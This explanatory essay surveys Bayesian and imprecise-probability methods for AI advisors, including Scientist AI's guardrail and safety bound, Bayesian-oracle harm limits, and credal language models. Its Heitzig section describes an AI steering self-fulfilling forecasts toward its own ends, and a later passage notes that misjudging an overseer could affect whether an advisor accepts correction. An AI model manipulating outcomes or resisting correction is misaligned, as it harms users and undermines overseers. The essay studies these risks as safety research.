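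Developers can ignore the refutation for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Cooper's result and Dagum and Luby's do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They rule out fast general methods if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved.

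### Knowing every consequence

Coherence also requires an advisor to know everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an advisor that is certain of the rules of arithmetic must also be certain that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Frank Nelson Cole, who presented this factorization in 1903, said it took him three years of Sundays to find.

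Bayes' rule in its usual form does not cover what an advisor learns when a user offers an argument instead of a fact. Suppose an advisor has read a contract and told the user that it is sound, and the user points out that clauses 4 and 19 contradict each other. A coherent advisor would have known this from the text, so the remark would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and change nothing. A real advisor that missed the contradiction should change its answer. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that does learn this way. It assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and those probabilities become coherent in the limit, but it is far too slow to use.

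### Results minus the cost of computing

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should allow for limited time, information and computing power. Simon's idea, bounded rationality, explains why a sensible person may stop searching at the first option that is good enough. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later developed resource-rational analysis, which states the standard more exactly. Among the methods a system is able to run, the best is the one with the highest

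expected value of the resulting decisions − expected cost of the computation.

Suppose an advisor must recommend treatment A or B, and its evidence gives A a 0.7 chance of being better. It cannot calculate that number, but it can simulate cases in which A wins 70% of the time, and recommend whichever treatment wins more of them. If a correct recommendation is worth $1, the results are:

| Simulated cases | Chance of a correct recommendation | Net value at 1 cent per case | Net value at 3 cents per case |
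|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 57.0¢ | 55.0¢ |
| 3 | 0.61 | 58.4¢ | 52.4¢ |
| 5 | 0.63 | 58.5¢ | 48.5¢ |
| 7 | 0.65 | 58.0¢ | 44.0¢ |

If each simulated case costs 1 cent, the advisor should simulate five cases. At 3 cents it should simulate only one, and it would then recommend A to 70% of identical patients and B to the other 30%. Those recommendations are inconsistent, but no other number of cases gives better value at that price.

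This standard is weak for advisors because one party usually pays for the computation and another suffers from the mistakes. A developer who pays 3 cents per case and values a correct answer at $1 will stop after one case. But if the wrong treatment would cost the patient $1,000, dozens of cases would be worth paying for. A developer can also excuse almost any shortcut by assuming a high enough cost of computation, so the standard constrains developers only if someone else can check the costs and the stakes.

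### Is partial coherence worth having?

Moving part of the way toward coherence can help. In Joyce's example, moving from credences of 0.6 and 0.2 to the coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the average squared error by 0.01, whether the claim is true or false. Moving only halfway, to 0.65 and 0.25, lowers it by 0.0075, three quarters of the full improvement, and halves the sure loss that a bookmaker could impose.

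These gains are small, and repairing incoherence can make a correct credence wrong, as with the trick coin in the previous section. Incoherence may be more useful as a warning. When an advisor gives different probabilities for the same claim, it can use more computation on that question, for example by reasoning longer or running code, which can bring its updates closer to Bayes' rule.

A developer can also make the advisor coherent about only the few variables that a decision depends on. For a single yes-or-no variable, Bayes' rule takes one multiplication once the likelihood ratio is known. The hard part is choosing the variable and estimating the ratio.

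### A Bayesian controller around an ordinary model

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind. The design leaves the language model unchanged and applies Bayes' rule in the controller, the software that decides which models, tools or human experts to consult and when to stop. Making the model itself fully Bayesian would require keeping a probability distribution over its parameters, which would take far too much computation. The model's own word probabilities are a poor substitute because they mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model can split its probability between "yes" and "certainly" while giving almost no probability to "no".

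Their main example is an assistant that writes a computer program to a user's specification. The controller keeps one credence, the probability that the current draft will pass all its tests. It can consult several agents, such as one that writes drafts, one that finds similar programs and one that checks for security flaws, and each has a known cost. The controller treats every message from an agent as evidence, and updates by a modified form of Bayes' rule:

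new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

The exponent α is a reliability weight for the agent. The update is Bayes' rule when α = 1 and tempered when α is below 1. The likelihood ratio comes from past tasks, where the controller can compare each agent's messages with the test results.

Suppose half of all first drafts pass, so the prior odds are 1. The security checker gives a warning, and in the past only 20% of drafts with that warning passed. That is odds of 0.25, and since the prior odds are 1, the likelihood ratio is also 0.25. If the checker's weight is 0.5, the ratio is raised to the power 0.5, which gives 0.5, and the credence falls to 0.33 instead of 0.20. The controller then has a second language model review the draft, and the model approves it. In the past 80% of the drafts this model approved passed, which gives a ratio of 4. With a weight of 1, the odds rise to 2 and the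 credence to 0.67.

The controller then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Say that a working program is worth 10 units, a faulty one costs the user 30, and running the full tests costs 4:

| Action | Expected value at a credence of 0.67 | Expected value at a credence of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the draft now | −3.3 | 5.6 |
| Run the tests, deliver only if it passes | 2.7 | 4.9 |
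| Deliver nothing | 0 | 0 |

The controller should run the tests at 0.67 but skip them at 0.89, because the information they could provide is then no longer worth 4 units.

The second column also shows how the design can fail. If the controller asks the same reviewer again, it will probably get the same approval. If it counts that approval as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises its credence to 0.89. It then delivers the draft untested, although a third of such drafts are faulty, and loses 3.3 units on average. This is the same mistake as treating a user's repeated "it's B" as new evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues recognize the danger and suggest using lower weights or modeling the errors that an agent's messages share.

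Their suggested formula for the weights is also flawed, because it penalizes each agent for its total prediction error on past tasks, which grows every time the controller consults the agent. A good agent with an average error of 0.2 has a total of 20 after 100 tasks. A coin-flipping agent has an average error of about 0.7, but its total after 10 tasks is only about 7, so it gets the higher weight. Using average error would fix this.

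The controller includes messages from people in the same calculation. It can estimate a user's reliability from how often their past judgments on similar questions proved right, and weight their next judgment accordingly. But it can only learn this where outcomes eventually become known, as they do when a program is tested. Advice about a career or a moral dilemma may never get a clear result.

Papamarkou and colleagues list other limits. It is hard to estimate how probable a free-text message would be if the draft were good or if it were bad, and a mapping learned from old tasks may stop working when the tasks change. Calculating the exact value of consulting another agent requires considering every later message and decision, so a practical controller would look only one step ahead. They also concede that there is little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse than a system with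 an explicit Bayesian layer, especially on short tasks with low stakes. Their examples are untested sketches. Even a controller that worked perfectly would not determine how the language model words its answer, so a credence of 0.67 could still reach the user as "this should work fine".

### A predictor that separates claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the Bayesian credences into the model. Its design, Scientist AI, centers on a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor's target is the posterior obtained by updating a broad prior, which favors simpler causal explanations, on a fixed set of training data. Calculating that posterior exactly is infeasible, so the predictor is a neural network that approximates it.

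The training data separate claims from facts. A record counts as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor learns that the society made this claim and must infer separately whether it is true. For any record of the form "someone claimed x", training requires the predictor to consider "x is true" as one possible explanation of the claim.

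Suppose five websites claim that a drug is safe, the prior is 0.5, and each website would be twice as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. Five independent claims would raise the credence to 0.97. If four of the websites copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence, and the credence should be 0.67. A system that records who said what and when may be able to tell these cases apart. It can also treat a user's objection as the event "this user denied x", which is the proposition an advisor should update on according to Schoenfield's result.

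The separation depends on sorting the records correctly, and Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the sorting process without providing an algorithm. If a falsehood enters the data as a fact, it gets a credence of 1, and conditionalizing on later evidence can never lower it. Recording a truth as a mere claim is much safer, because other evidence can still support it, so their rule of treating doubtful records as claims is sensible. The predictor must also learn what "x is true" means on subjects where it rarely or never sees a confirmed example, because nearly all the data outside mathematics and science are claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many claims, but they present it as an assumption to test.

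### Training that ignores consequences

Training a model on human raters' approval selects answers for their effect on people. Scientist AI's training scores the predictor only on how closely it approximates the posterior for a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened or would happen after they released its answers, though they may record such events as data for a later version. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training does not reward it for producing one consequence rather than another.

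Bengio and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Some ways of relabeling future events leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. The training process must treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line at random, and the predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that meets the same condition cannot steer the point toward +5 from every position, because any pull toward +5 on one side requires an equal pull toward −5 on the other. It could still steer the point toward 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition rules out only some kinds of steering.

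The design also deals with forecasts that change what they predict, such as a warning that causes a bank run. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 20%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. The surrounding software, rather than the predictor, chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Those rules could favor the forecast that leads to less harm.

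### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by a set threshold or more, the system withholds it. Because this measure is relative, it treats some very different increases in risk almost identically. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by about 0.69, and going from 10% to 18% raises them by about 0.68. A threshold of 0.7 allows both increases and a threshold of 0.6 blocks both, though most people would worry only about the increase from 10% to 18%.

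The guardrail also relies on silence being the safe choice, which it isn't when someone urgently asks how to treat a poisoning. Unlike a fixed rule, the guardrail depends on the predictor's credences, so it fails if the predictor underestimates the harm.

The safety theorem concerns this last danger. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm above an acceptable total. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most C × R. If all possible predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's parameters are random, before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

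The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument rests on the claims that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because no training signal points toward dangerous predictors, and that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the misjudgments were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000.

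The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the errors of a neural network are rarely independent. If the predictor wrongly learned that a certain kind of encouragement is harmless, that one error could cause all 10,000 misjudgments, and the probability would be closer to 0.01. The paper accepts that its estimate of rarity can be badly wrong if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score barely penalizes. It also accepts that nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

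The bound covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. It excludes:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse, and queries designed to trick the system
- agents that someone builds on top of the predictor, and several predictors interacting
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged

It also measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the real world, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count. Even if a predictor matched the posterior exactly, the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total, which the developer has to check separately. The accuracy argument assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior with enough training. That is a large assumption because inference is so hard, and the paper offers no working system to support it.

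### A cautious bound on harm

An earlier proposal deals more directly with the gap between the posterior and the real world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when it does not know which theory of the world is correct. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates could hide that member's warning, but taking the highest estimate from any plausible member would not.

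Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and that under them an action causes harm with probability 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The posterior-weighted average is 0.067, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. The cautious method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With α = 0.05, it keeps the second theory, since 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and drops the third, since 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept, which is 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the action.

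By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, however much data arrives. As long as it is kept, the highest estimate is at least as large as the true probability of harm. The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do in a conversation. It does not cover misspecification, because the true theory must be among those considered and have a prior above zero. If that prior is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.005. In this example, an α that low would also keep the third theory and raise the estimate to 0.9.

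Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten options over up to 25 rounds. A hidden string of ten bits determined the average rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely explored and earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, so explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories. With equal priors on the 1,024 possible strings, a 95% guarantee would have required α below 0.00005, which is well within the range where the agent earns little.

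Limiting the risk of each action also does not ensure a low total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many agents explode when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 actions at that limit carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. An advisor that answers thousands of questions would need a far stricter limit for each answer, or a limit on the total risk.

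## Using ranges of probability instead of single numbers

The cautious guardrail at the end of the previous section used a set of probabilities, which a strict Bayesian would have averaged into one. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley defend sets of probabilities as a standard for belief in general. They think evidence often doesn't justify a single number, however much computing power the reasoner has.

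### Weak evidence and balanced evidence

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. A credence of 0.5 that it will land heads next time has a lot of evidence behind it. A second coin is bent, and you have never seen anyone toss it. Nothing you know favors either side, so 0.5 seems natural here too, but there is almost no evidence behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) follows Joyce in distinguishing the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the way it points. A credence of 0.5 gives the balance for both coins but doesn't show that there is much more evidence about the first.

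Sometimes weak evidence doesn't suggest any particular probability. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes an urn of a hundred marbles whose colors you know nothing about. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if you treat black and not black as equally likely, but 1/11 if you treat the eleven basic colors named in English as equally likely.

A strict Bayesian can answer the point about the coins. If you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head moves your credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.505 for the first coin, but from 0.5 to 0.67 for the bent coin. The difference in weight therefore affects how each credence would respond to new evidence, and an advisor could report it by adding "but I have little to go on". The encyclopedia accepts this, but notes that someone who maximizes expected value will still pay the same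 for a bet on either coin. Defenders of ranges think it is reasonable to prefer the coin with the known record.

Ranges also arise when an advisor knows the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related. If a flight has a 0.7 chance of being on time and the connecting train has a 0.6 chance, the chance that both are on time is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how often the same storms delay both.

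### Updating a credal set

A credal set contains every probability distribution that the reasoner has not ruled out. The lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to a claim is the claim's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. When evidence arrives, the reasoner updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, and the updated distributions form the new set.

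In the four-option question, the advisor's credence was 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B before the user said B. Suppose the advisor knows only that the user's reliability is between 0.25 and 0.7. Each reliability in that range gives one member of the set, and the posteriors are:

| Option | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| C, D | 0.07 | 0.15 |

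A strict Bayesian would average over the possible reliabilities instead. With equal weight on 0.25 and 0.7, the average is 0.475, which gives B a probability of 0.40 and A 0.37, so the advisor answers B. If it gives 60% of the weight to 0.25, the average drops to 0.43 and the advisor answers A. When the advisor has no evidence for one weighting over the other, its answer depends on an arbitrary choice. Using a range makes this dependence visible but doesn't determine which answer to give.

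### Three ways to choose

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for acting on a credal set. Three of them are:

- worst-case expectation: choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest
- E-admissibility: keep every option that is best according to at least one member
- interval dominance: discard an option if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option

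On the quiz question, the worst-case rule picks A, because A's lower probability is 0.23 and B's is 0.20. The other two rules discard C and D but keep both A and B.

The rules differ more on the medical problem, in which treatment causes 3 units of harm and an untreated infection causes 10. Suppose the advisor may also be able to order a perfectly accurate test, which causes 1 unit of harm through delay. If the chance of infection is between 0.2 and 0.5, treating causes 3 units, waiting causes between 2 and 5, and testing first causes between 1.6 and 2.5. The rules then give these recommendations:

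| Chance of infection | Test available? | Worst case | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.5 | no | treat | treat | treat |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | no | treat | treat or wait | treat or wait |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | yes | test | test | test or wait |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | yes | test | test or wait | test or wait |

When a rule leaves two options, the advisor can decline to choose and present both to the patient. It will ask for more information only if a designer has listed asking as an option and assigned it a penalty.

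In the third row, interval dominance does not rule out waiting, even though testing is better at every probability in the range. It compares the harm of waiting when the chance of infection is 0.2 with the harm of testing when the chance is 0.5, but the chance can't have both values at once. Its advantage is that it needs only the upper and lower figures for each option. The worst-case rule gives a recommendation unless two options tie, but a single pessimistic probability in the range can determine that recommendation. When no test is available and the range is 0.01 to 0.31, it recommends treatment, although waiting is better across almost the whole range.

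### Turning down a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for acting on ranges is acceptable. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, the reverse of a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss.

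Anyone with a single credence in rain will accept at least one bet, because A is favorable if that credence is below 0.6 and B is favorable if it is above 0.4. But suppose your credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and B's from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility permits you to refuse each bet, so you may turn down both and miss the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

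Elga considers three repairs. The first is to bet as though your credence were the midpoint, 0.45, but then your evidence would fix an exact price for every bet, which defenders of ranges denied it could do. The second is to let your range narrow when you act, so that refusing A makes you more confident of rain, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. The third is to require your second choice to fit your first. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from bet B whether or not anyone offered bet A.

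Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that accepting A will lead them to accept B, which guarantees $5, and that refusing A will lead them to refuse B, which gains nothing. They therefore accept both. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Bradley and Steele defend the permissive rules too, arguing that they allow you to refuse both bets but don't require it.

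An advisor that uses ranges of probability may be unable to foresee a user's later choices. If the user asks about bet A in one conversation and bet B in another, and the advisor keeps no memory between them, it can recommend refusing each bet even though taking both would guarantee a profit. An advisor with a single fixed credence avoids this mistake even without memory. That is a practical reason to prefer single numbers for questions such as insurance and investment, where users make many linked choices.

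### Evidence that widens the range

A second objection concerns dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of probability no matter what the evidence turns out to be. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Roger White. You know nothing about a claim X, so your credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

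Your credence in heads was exactly 0.5 before the toss. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so each member's credence in heads equals its credence in X, and your credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1. The range would have widened just as much if "not X" had landed facing up.

The same thing happens when an advisor hears from a stranger. Suppose it has a well-supported credence of 0.5 that a drug will help a patient, and a user of unknown reliability says that it will. The drug will help exactly when the user is right, so the advisor's new credence equals its estimate of the user's reliability. If that could be anything from 0 to 1, the remark widens the advisor's credence from 0.5 to the full range, and the advisor no longer has a useful estimate.

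Dilation can also make free information unwelcome. Before someone looks at the coin, a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays $1 for heads has an expected profit of 10 cents. After they look, its worst-case expected profit is a loss of 40 cents, so they would refuse it if they follow the worst-case rule. They would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to see the coin. Elga mentions in the errata that some find this consequence counterintuitive.

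Defenders reply that the widening is reasonable. Imagine a committee whose members hold different single credences in X. They all start at 0.5 for heads and disagree after seeing the coin, though none has made a mistake. The two outcomes also produce different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so giving up ranges would not necessarily avoid them. Even if the widening is reasonable, an advisor that lost its opinion after every anonymous comment would be useless. A narrower range for reliability fixes this. If the advisor knows that users are right about such drugs between 45% and 60% of the time, its credence widens only to that range.

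### A range too wide to learn from

An advisor whose credal set covers the full range from 0 to 1 cannot learn from evidence. Suppose an advisor knows nothing about whether a chemical is safe and adopts this range for the probability that it is. A study then produces a result that is 100 times more probable if the chemical is safe than if it is not. This raises a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.99, but it raises 0.0001 only to 0.01, and the set contains even lower starting probabilities. Every value between 0 and 1 is still the result of updating some starting probability, so the range is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it occurs even though each probability in the set is updated exactly by Bayes' rule.

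A slightly narrower range solves this case. If the advisor starts with 0.01 to 0.99, the study moves the range to between 0.50 and 0.9999, and a second, independent study of the same strength raises the lower end to 0.99. Walley took this view and considered the full range a trivial model of little practical use.

The set of reliabilities in the four-option example has the same fault. Each member puts all its probability on one reliability between 0.25 and 0.7, so even a thousand checked answers from the user would not narrow the range. For the range to narrow, each member must spread its probability over several reliabilities. Suppose each member's starting estimate carries the weight of two checked answers, and the share of those counted as right varies across members from almost 0 to almost 1. If the user then gets 7 of 10 questions right, the estimated reliability is between 7/12 and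 9/12, or 0.58 and 0.75. After 70 out of 100, it is between 0.69 and 0.71.

The range depends heavily on the number of imaginary answers. With 200 instead of two, the range after 7 out of 10 would still run from 0.03 to 0.99. Vallinder argues that choosing any such number is inconsistent with the original case for ranges. If the evidence must determine which probability functions belong in the set, a reasoner with little evidence has to include nearly all of them, even those that change least with new evidence, and inertia will affect almost every belief. Allowing personal judgment in choosing the initial set avoids this problem, but Vallinder thinks it removes much of the advantage over ordinary Bayesianism. Seamus Bradley is more optimistic, and argues that some imprecise models learn better than precise ones.

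Vallinder's argument seems to refute the claim that ranges let a reasoner avoid arbitrary choices altogether. It is a weaker objection to a developer using ranges, because the developer can set an initial range for user reliability from past conversations in which the right answer later became known.

### Language models that answer with sets

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a language model to produce a range of probability for each answer. They train five adapters for the model, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. The adapters use different settings and different random samples of the same training data. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system then applies a rule called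 interval dominance, which rules out an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it presents all the remaining answers.

For open-ended questions, the system first groups answers by meaning. In one example, some of the five adapters gave the highest probability to "special" as the first word and others to "Special", so the system could not choose a first word. But all five classified the candidate answers as having the same meaning, and the lower probability (the bottom of the range) for those answers together was 0.776, so the system committed to an answer.

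Manchingal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In some tests they replaced or altered the passage or fact that the question depended on:

| Test | Commits | Correct when it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science questions | 87–92% | 96–99% |
| Same, with the supporting fact corrupted | 65–71% | 89–96% |
| Open questions about a passage | 31–48% | 91–96% |
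| Same, with the passage corrupted | 4–8% | 22–33% |

The credal set gives the system a rule for when to stop answering, without anyone having to tune a threshold, and the system mostly stopped committing to an answer when the passage no longer supported one. But most of the benefit seems to come from having five adapters. When the researchers averaged the same five adapters and answered only the 80% of passage questions with the greatest confidence, accuracy on one model was 84.5%, compared with 85.0% for the credal version.

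A developer can also set a penalty κ for wrong answers, with a right answer worth 1 and abstaining worth 0. Under the worst-case rule, the advisor then answers only when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). This threshold is 0.5 when κ = 1 and 0.8 when κ = 4. With κ = 0.5, one model answered 54% of the passage questions with 93% accuracy. With κ = 4, it answered 16% and got all of them right. On the four-option question above, neither A nor B has a lower probability that reaches 0.5, so an advisor with κ = 1 would abstain.

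These ranges measure disagreement among five ways of training the same model. If the original model has learned a popular misconception, all five adapters may share it and commit to it. No user disputes an answer in the experiments, so they also don't show whether such a system would give in to a user who did.

### Sets for forecasts that affect the outcome

Some forecasts have several self-consistent answers because announcing the forecast affects the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the reply. Announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. An AI system that picks one of these answers is also choosing the startup's chance of success, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use such choices for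 its own ends.

Under this proposal, the system reports a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could turn out to be correct if readers adopted any part of it as their answer, or got no answer. If several sets qualify, the system reports the smallest. Heitzig proves that this smallest set always exists and is never empty. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary single probability.

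When the answer must be an interval and people react in a sufficiently regular way, one end of the interval is the probability of success if the system gives no answer, and the other is the value that repeated announcements would settle on. If the startup has a 0.4 chance without a forecast, announcing 0.4 would discourage investors and lower its chance to about 0.31. Announcing that would lower it further, and the process would end at 0.1, so the system reports 0.1 to 0.4. A variant that treats all the self-consistent values equally reports 0.1 to 0.9.

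The system no longer chooses, but the result depends heavily on its estimate of what would happen if it stayed silent. An estimate of 0.79 would extend the interval down to 0.1, while 0.81 would extend it up to 0.9. The rule also does not take harm into account. For the bank in the previous section, forecasts of 5% and 90% would each prove accurate. If depositors would also panic at silence, the smallest consistent answer is 90%, and publishing it would cause a run that a forecast of 5% would have prevented. In such cases, an open and audited rule that selects the less harmful forecast seems better than a neutral one.

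### Grading and using ranges

An overseer can use a strictly proper measure to reward an advisor for reporting its real credence when that credence is a single number. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no such measure exists for ranges. For example, if the overseer checks only whether the observed frequency falls inside the range, an advisor that always answers "0 to 1" will pass. If the overseer also penalizes wide ranges, the advisor has a reason to report a narrower range than its evidence supports.

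Manchingal and colleagues' test of the credal language models shows the first problem. They sorted multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by the model's confidence, and the observed accuracy fell inside the average interval in 24 of them. But the intervals were on average 0.40 to 0.48 wide, so accuracy could easily fall inside them. In the most confident groups, the intervals were only 0.02 to 0.04 wide, and accuracy fell below them in four of six cases. Heitzig suggests avoiding the scoring problem by training and scoring the network on single probabilities and having separate software construct the set from them.

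Even an ungraded range can help an overseer set limits. Heitzig proposes a guardrail that uses the upper probability of harm and chooses whether to release an answer, withhold it or defer to someone else. A hospital's safety board could let an advisor recommend a drug when the upper probability of an allergy is below 2%, forbid it when the lower probability is above 2%, and require a pharmacist's decision when the range includes 2%. If the advisor gave only a single estimate of 1.9%, its recommendation would go through without anyone checking how much evidence supported the estimate.

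Users need to know why a range is wide as well as its end points. A wide range can mean that there is little evidence or that two good sources contradict each other, and a patient might act differently in each case. In the four-option example, "between 20% and 64%" doesn't help a user choose an answer. The advisor knows that the range is wide only because the user's reliability on this subject is unknown, so it would do better to ask how the user arrived at B.

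## What happens when the advisor misjudges how reliable the user is

If a user doesn't explain how they arrived at B, the advisor still has to assume how reliable they are. Suppose it assumes r = 0.7 when users are right about this subject only 40% of the time. It switches its answer to B with a credence of 0.64, though the correct credence is 0.33 and A is still more likely. The advisor has followed Bayes' rule exactly, yet it gives the worse answer. A similar mistake about an overseer's rationality could affect whether the advisor accepts correction.

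### Counting one opinion several times

An advisor can know the user's reliability r exactly and still have a wrong model of the user, for example if it counts a repeated opinion as new evidence. If r = 0.4 and the user says "it's B" three times, the advisor multiplies the odds of B by 8 and raises its credence in B to 0.67 instead of 0.33. Tempering with an exponent of 1/3 corrects this, because 8^(1/3) is 2, the likelihood ratio for a single statement.

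Tempering works here only because the exponent matches the number of repetitions. If the user says B ten times, the advisor's credence in B still rises to 0.72 with the same exponent. If three people had reached B independently, a credence of 0.67 would have been correct, and tempering would wrongly have kept it at 0.33.

Most groups of users fall between these extremes. Suppose that after one user says B, each later user copies that answer with probability 1/2 and otherwise judges independently. A later user then says B with probability 0.7 if B is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, so each one multiplies the odds by only 7/6:

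| Users who say B | Credence if all are independent | Credence if half of later users copy | Exponent that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

No single exponent is right for every row. If the advisor knows who might have copied whom, it should calculate the likelihood ratios from that knowledge. Tempering is a fallback for when the advisor suspects copying but can't describe it.

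Tempering also can't correct evidence that points the wrong way. On a trick question that only 10% of users get right, the advisor's credence in B should fall from 0.20 to 0.08 when the user answers B. An advisor that assumes r = 0.7 raises it to 0.64 instead, or to 0.32 if it tempers with an exponent of 1/3. A strong prior would also limit the damage, but it would weaken the effect of good evidence too.

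### Settling on the closest wrong hypothesis

More data usually rescues an advisor whose hypotheses include the truth, because the posterior gathers around it. When the truth is missing, the posterior tends to settle on the hypothesis that is closest to it. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

divergence = average of log(true probability of an observation ÷ its probability under the hypothesis)

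The average covers observations as the world really produces them. R. H. Berk studied this behavior in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for infinitely many hypotheses in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). For a finite list, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the main conditions: every hypothesis has some prior probability, every divergence is finite, and one divergence is smaller than all the rest. For infinite sets, Kleijn and van der Vaart require that the prior put enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the set not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show why extra assumptions are necessary.

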